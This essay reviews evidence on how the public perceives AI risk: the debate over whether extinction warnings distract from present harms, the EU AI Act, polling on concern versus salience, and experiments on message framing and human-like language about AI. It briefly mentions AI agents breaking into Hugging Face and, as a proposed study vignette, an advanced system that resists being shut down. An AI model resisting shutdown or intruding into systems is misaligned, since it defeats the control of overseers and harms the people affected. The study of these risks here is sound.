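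Concern about present harms may also have drawn attention to the risk of extinction. Fortune (2026) compares Coxon with researchers who had resigned before him. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, there was no large public backlash against AI for his warning to build on. In February and March 2026, polls first found a majority of Americans opposed to new data centres, which use large amounts of electricity and water. If Fortune is right that this opposition made people more receptive to Coxon, concern about a present harm helped to spread the warning about a future one. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives more weight to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's breakthrough in mathematics and the appeal of a frightening story. Any of these could have contributed, and there is no way to test how people would have responded in September 2026 without the data centres.

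The break-ins are also a poor proxy for the harms that most critics of extinction talk have in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor think the media neglect dangers such as cyberattacks that could bring down the internet and slower damage to journalism. A test of the distraction hypothesis would need to check whether stories about wrongful arrests, stolen wages or deepfakes became rarer after 8 September. So far the comparison shows that journalists preferred one kind of safety story to another.

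### Laws and money after 2023

Interest in extinction from AI jumped in the spring of 2023. If this had strongly distracted people from present harms, attention to those harms should have dropped soon afterwards. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" rose after that spring. Searches for critics such as Bender, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, stayed about level or rose, and several critics gained Twitter followers faster than before. Copyright was a possible exception. After allowing for general interest in AI, searches for it tended to fall when searches about extinction rose, but people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

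Foundations also kept funding work on present harms. In 2023 the Ford and MacArthur foundations made large grants to groups that do this work, including DAIR. On 1 November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for similar work, without saying over how many years. In Congress, members of both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also covered present harms. Buolamwini, who had warned that talk of hypothetical dangers shifts resources and legislative attention, called the order quite comprehensive.

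Britain's AI Safety Summit that November is evidence on the other side. Three of its four round tables on risk were on subjects connected to existential risk, and only one covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organizers said they did not want to minimize those problems but thought existing international processes and national governments could handle them better. That is a reasonable division of work if the other institutions do their part. Still, a gathering of world leaders devoted most of its discussion of risk to future dangers.

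The evidence from 2023 makes a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms very unlikely, but it does not rule out a smaller loss. ChatGPT had raised interest in everything to do with AI, and groups that study bias might have received even more money if donors had heard less about extinction. Many grants also take months to arrange, so some of the money donors announced in 2023 may reflect earlier priorities.

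Narayanan was among those who changed their minds about the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared in 2025, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had stopped believing the argument more than a year earlier. He separated the worry that talk of extinction would affect individual opinion from the worry that it would affect the coalitions that influence policy, and thought neither had proved justified. His main example was the Biden order, by then revoked, which had benefited campaigners for both AI safety and AI ethics even though they were reluctant to work together.

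Narayanan's 2026 essay with Kapoor comes closer to his old position without returning to it. Like Richards and colleagues, they think the warnings are sincere but counterproductive, and they question whether more urgent warnings lead to better policy. But someone could believe that Coxon received far too much attention and still agree with what Narayanan said in 2025, because news coverage of one danger does not necessarily make the public or lawmakers less concerned about others.

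Lawmakers became more interested in extinction after Coxon's post. According to an account Mowshowitz quotes, Nate Soares had arranged to meet one member of Congress in Washington, but about six came and asked urgent questions, such as how much time was left. Action on present harms also continued. The eight attorneys general sued OpenAI over risks to children five weeks after the resignation. They had probably begun preparing before it, so the suits show only that the new worry about extinction did not stop them.

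### Did extinction talk weaken the EU's AI Act?

Kayser-Bril makes the most specific claim about legislation. He suggests that the companies' talk of future catastrophes helped weaken the European Union's AI Act, which sets rules for AI according to how risky its use is. His evidence is a sequence of events. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the sentence about extinction in a speech. Moments later she praised American companies' voluntary rules, and a few months after that, he says, she pushed to water down much of the Act.

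Von der Leyen did change her language, but in the same speech she called the Act a model for the world and asked lawmakers to adopt it as soon as possible. She wanted companies to follow its principles voluntarily until it came into force.

The Act's treatment of present harms also became stricter in several respects while extinction was most in the news. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. In June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, the European Parliament voted for a tougher version, and it reached a deal with national governments that December. The final law bans several practices that the 2021 proposal did not, including using software to infer emotions in workplaces and schools (with exceptions for medical and safety uses) and collecting face images in bulk from the internet to build recognition databases. It also requires public bodies and some companies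 to assess the effects on people's rights before they use certain high-risk systems.

Other parts became weaker, but mostly for reasons unrelated to extinction. The Parliament wanted to ban live facial recognition in public places, but governments insisted on exceptions for the police. Developers can avoid the high-risk rules if they conclude that their system performs only a narrow task or otherwise poses no significant risk. Governments had asked for such an exemption in December 2022, before the pause letter.

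In the final weeks of talks on the EU's AI Act, negotiators bargained hardest over the most powerful general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for these models instead of binding rules, because they feared that regulation would hold back European companies. This would have weakened the part of the law most relevant to people who fear a catastrophe. The final Act kept binding duties, including tests and incident reports for models that might pose large-scale risks.

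The Commission's main attempt to loosen the Act came in November 2025, when it proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring and lending. The EU has since adopted a delay. This was a setback for people who care about discrimination, but it came more than two years after von der Leyen's speech. The Commission justified the delay by citing the burden on business and the lack of finished technical standards, familiar arguments against regulation that a company can make without mentioning extinction. The warnings may still have helped AI executives gain access to European leaders, but the public record of amendments would not show any such influence.

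## Which framing helps the public understand AI risk or act on it?

A message about AI can help people understand a danger accurately, make them worry about it more, or get them to act, such as by signing a petition. It can easily do one of these without the others. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main fear about AI is losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate people. He had both kinds of danger in mind, but he told the reporter, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

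### Many people worry about AI, but few put it first

Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about an issue, while salience is how high they rank it among all issues. Gallup measures salience by asking Americans each month to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that 1% named the advancement of computers or technology, the category that would include AI, in April, August and September 2026. Less than half a percent named it in each of the other six months from January to September, so the nine-month average is roughly half a percent. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% named inflation.

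The Gallup figure may slightly understate how many people have AI in mind. Someone who expects AI to take their job might answer "unemployment", which Gallup counts separately, although only 1% gave that answer in September. The September interviews also began a week before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so they could capture only part of the reaction to his warning.

Concern is much higher. In the Associated Press-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, taken the week after Coxon resigned. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. A poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in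 October asked about particular dangers, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the results:

| Possible result of AI's growth | Americans who see a high risk of it |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People can no longer make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
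| Human extinction | 33% |

Extinction came last, though a third of people still called it a "high risk". They may not have meant the same thing by this. One person may think extinction is likely, while another thinks even a 5% chance is far too high. The poll is therefore better evidence of concern than of how well people understand the danger.

Americans worry more about other problems than about AI. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that half of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 74% for petrol and energy prices and 73% for food and consumer goods. Before November's midterm elections, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead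 Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports one poll that put living costs well ahead of AI and another in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. A candidate who ignored AI in general might therefore lose few votes, but could still win some by opposing a local data centre.

People can want AI regulated without making it a priority. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary regulatory plans. Each plan favoured safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and worked nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan if it favoured safety, about four times the effect of either of the other features. This preference was about as strong for AI at work as for AI in policing or war. But nobody in the experiment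 had to give up anything, such as a tax cut or a new hospital, to get safer AI, so it measured what people want from AI policy but not how high a priority it is for them.

The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to interest the public in AI's risks, found a similar gap in June 2025 between how concerned people are about AI and how important they consider it. It surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Asked about specific effects, 60% were concerned about AI disrupting relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Several polls, including Seismic's, have found that around 60% are also concerned about people losing control of AI. Because these figures are so close, a campaigner couldn't use levels of concern alone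 to decide which danger to talk about.

### A test of eighteen messages

In October 2025 Seismic, with the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tried to find out which dangers would move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The researchers wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans over two days. The messages also varied in tactic, such as stating a risk directly, appealing to what most people think, or telling a brief story.

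Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. The aim was to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In the simplest form of this method, called maximum difference scaling, a message's score is the number of times people pick it as best minus the number of times they pick it as worst, divided by the number of times it appears. If a message appears 100 times and people pick it as best 40 times and as worst 15 times, it scores 0.25. A score of zero means people picked it as best and worst equally often.

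| Theme | Overall result | Groups that responded relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, and the most consistent across its three messages | Women and people aged 65 and over |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often worst than best | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often worst than best | People aged 35 to 44 |
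| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

According to the paper's abstract and the summary in the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, existential risk did worst "across all demographics". The detailed results are a little less extreme, with existential risk last or second to last in most groups and fourth among the youngest adults.

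There were enough participants for this purpose, since each message appeared about 3,500 times, but there were few messages. One message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," sharply lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. If one badly chosen message can do that, the score for existential risk may also depend a good deal on which three messages represented it.

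The scores are also relative, because people had to pick a best and a worst message each time, even if all four moved them or none did. A theme's rank therefore doesn't show how many people it would persuade to act. The test did not offer participants a real petition either. In separate focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. They therefore rarely saw jobs as a political matter, which is a serious problem for a campaign that wants them to contact a politician.

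Polls from autumn 2026 differ from the message test on how existential risk compares with jobs. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. David Shor's polling also showed AI's importance to voters jumping around the time of Coxon's warning about extinction. Neither result refutes the message test, because people in the AP-NORC poll could call everything important, and "human control" is a milder phrase than extinction. But the test predates Coxon's resignation and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and people might respond differently to the same messages now.

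Trippenbach and colleagues, who take existential risk seriously, say they want to mobilize the public. They plan to start with harms people already care about and use public pressure to win rules that also reduce the chance of a catastrophe, such as safety testing before release and independent audits. They admit this could fail. Parents alarmed about chatbots might be satisfied with age limits, which would do nothing about AI that helps someone design a pathogen.

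A persuasive message may not be accurate. The test did not measure whether participants understood AI any better after reading the messages, and a false message could have ranked first. A campaigner who used only the scores would have a reason to exaggerate how many jobs AI has already destroyed. Trippenbach and colleagues note that American unemployment was only 4.2% when they wrote, so they suspect that people also worry about dignity and the quality of their work.

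### Why people might avoid talk of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the failure of extinction messages partly to how people react to thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, people reminded of death become anxious and defend their existing beliefs. They may dismiss or avoid a message about everyone dying even if they find it striking at first. People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly accelerating AI can seem unrealistic.

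The self-reference effect is the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. In a 1977 experiment, people remembered words better after judging whether the words described them. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a parent can easily imagine losing a child, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. But remembering something better doesn't necessarily lead people to act on it. It is also unclear how personal the fear about jobs is. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete. That is up seven points from a year earlier but far below the 65% of adults who see a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. Many people who think jobs are in danger apparently don't expect to lose their own.

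The Seismic survey provides mixed evidence on self-reference. Two groups in it were especially likely to take political action over AI. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" worried mostly about their own jobs and finances, as the theory would predict. The "World Guardians" felt that their jobs were fairly safe but were almost twice as likely as other people to worry that AI would make life harder for future generations. A message about future generations might work better for them than one about their own careers. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who expected AI to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety, but so did people who simply thought AI was risky or unpredictable.

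Vivid examples work through the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of a case. Trippenbach and colleagues illustrate this with the death of Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. Worldwide Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement, then rose with the news about Raine in August 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that such a story can make people think these deaths are more common than they are, but still recommend stories of this kind for raising AI's salience, "regardless of how common they may be".

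Getting people to act can conflict with helping them understand. A campaigner who tells a story could reduce the conflict by also giving a reliable figure, if one exists, such as how many chatbot users show signs of suicidal thinking. Warnings about extinction can create the same conflict. A detailed scenario may make an AI takeover feel more probable because it is easier to picture, though the details are not evidence that it will happen.

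Trippenbach and colleagues concede that nobody has shown directly that any of these mechanisms explains reactions to AI messages. Their own test raises some doubts, because plain statements of risk about jobs and children did better than vivid stories, while the availability heuristic might lead one to expect the opposite. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion, even though it was about mass death. They attribute this to the millions of people who still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That explanation fits Europe and Japan better than the United States, where the film first appeared and where few people had lived through an air raid. Another possible explanation is that the film showed ordinary families in and around Kansas City, so viewers could picture the catastrophe happening to people like themselves.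 A warning about AI could do the same by describing, for example, one town after a cyberattack has cut off its water and electricity.

### Does human-like language about AI mislead people?

Some critics, including DAIR in its reply to the pause letter, think describing AI in human terms distorts how the public understands it and whom people blame for its harms. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

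Hou and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. The excerpts covered either language models or the systems that recommend videos and products. The researchers edited each set into two versions with the same content. For example, one version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

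The wording made very little difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 attitudes, including whom people blamed when AI caused harm, whether they expected people to lose control of it, and whether they would prefer an AI doctor. Across the two topics combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 and was inconclusive on whether AI would match human teachers. People who read the human-like version did not noticeably shift blame from developers to the AI. An earlier study co-written by Emily Bender also found no overall effect of human-like language on trust in AI products.

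This is evidence against the idea that one article that repeatedly describes AI in human terms quickly changes what people think about AI. As Hou and colleagues point out, it is weaker evidence about the effect of reading such articles for years. People who already talk about chatbots "thinking" may not notice a few more examples, and going without them for 38 minutes, the average time the study took, is unlikely to undo the habit. Some critics also object to the language because they think it is false, and that objection would stand even if the language affected nobody's opinions.

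A separate group of 97 people read Hou and colleagues' "Doomsday" packet, which warned of catastrophic risks and other large-scale harms from AI. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. Hou and colleagues report the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors. For the change in views about society, the factor was over 147,000, meaning that the answers were that many times more probable if the packet had an effect than if it had none. A factor this high shows that views almost certainly changed, but not that the change was large.

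The result on safety testing is less certain. Its Bayes factor was only about 37, and readers answered different questions before and after the reading. If the later questions prompted more doubt, confidence would have fallen even if the packet had no effect. Readers of the other packets answered the same questions, so comparing the two groups would show how much of the fall the warnings caused.

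The packet about catastrophe made people gloomier about AI in general. The evidence was inconclusive on whether it also made them more likely to think that humanity would lose control of AI, one of the main routes to catastrophe. This differs somewhat from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it. The two studies asked different questions, and the packet study's 97 people may have been too few to reveal a modest change.

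Neither study shows that people understood AI better after reading about disaster. Losing confidence in safety tests improves someone's understanding only if they trusted the tests too much before, and experts disagree about how much trust the tests deserve. Researchers can measure understanding of present harms more easily because some questions have known answers, such as whether a particular hiring tool rejected more women than men. For future risks, they could still test whether people know that experts disagree and can identify which steps of an argument evidence supports.

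Knowing more about AI policy may not lead people to support it either. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany. People who looked for information about AI were more likely to have heard of the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal. But support for legal requirements for AI depended mainly on people's politics and on whether they thought the proposed rules were adequate. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who knew more about AI did support regulation more strongly. Both findings are correlations, so they can't show what would happen if a campaign taught people more.

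### Nobody seems to have tested the product-safety analogies

No published experiment seems to compare analogies with products such as tobacco, leaded petrol and unsafe cars to other ways of describing AI's risks. The Doomsday packet included a comparison with nuclear weapons, but it also included many other warnings, so the effect of the comparison alone is unknown.

The closest evidence concerns the metaphors people choose on their own to describe AI. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected more than 12,000 such metaphors from Americans over 12 months and sorted them into 20 common types. "God", "brain" and "thief" were among the best predictors of whether people trusted AI and used it, and people who called it a thief trusted it less. The metaphor may have made them distrustful, or they may have chosen it because they already were. Only an experiment that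 assigned metaphors at random could distinguish the two.

Such an experiment could use short passages about two dangers, hiring software that discriminates against women and an advanced system that resists being shut down. Each passage would have three versions: one comparing the danger to leaded petrol, one comparing it to the unsafe cars of the 1960s, and one giving the same facts about AI with no comparison. Every participant would read one of the six passages, chosen at random. The researchers would then measure the outcomes separately:

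- *Understanding*: a quiz would include points on which an analogy might mislead. Someone who reads that advanced AI is like leaded petrol might wrongly conclude that doctors have already measured the injuries. The comparison with cars might suggest that engineers can always learn from the first few accidents.
- *Concern and salience*: participants would rate how worried they were and also name the country's most important problem without a list, as in Gallup's poll.
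- *Action*: participants would get the chance to sign a real petition for outside testing of AI, a measure that people on both sides support.

The researchers should ask the questions again a month later, since the effect of a striking comparison may wear off quickly. They would also need a large sample. If 10% of people signed the petition after reading the plain version and 13% signed after reading an analogy, a study would need about 1,770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or roughly 10,600 across six groups. That is about as many as took part in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments combined. The leaded petrol version might collect the most signatures and produce the worst quiz scores, in which case campaigners would have to decide how much misunderstanding they were willing to cause.
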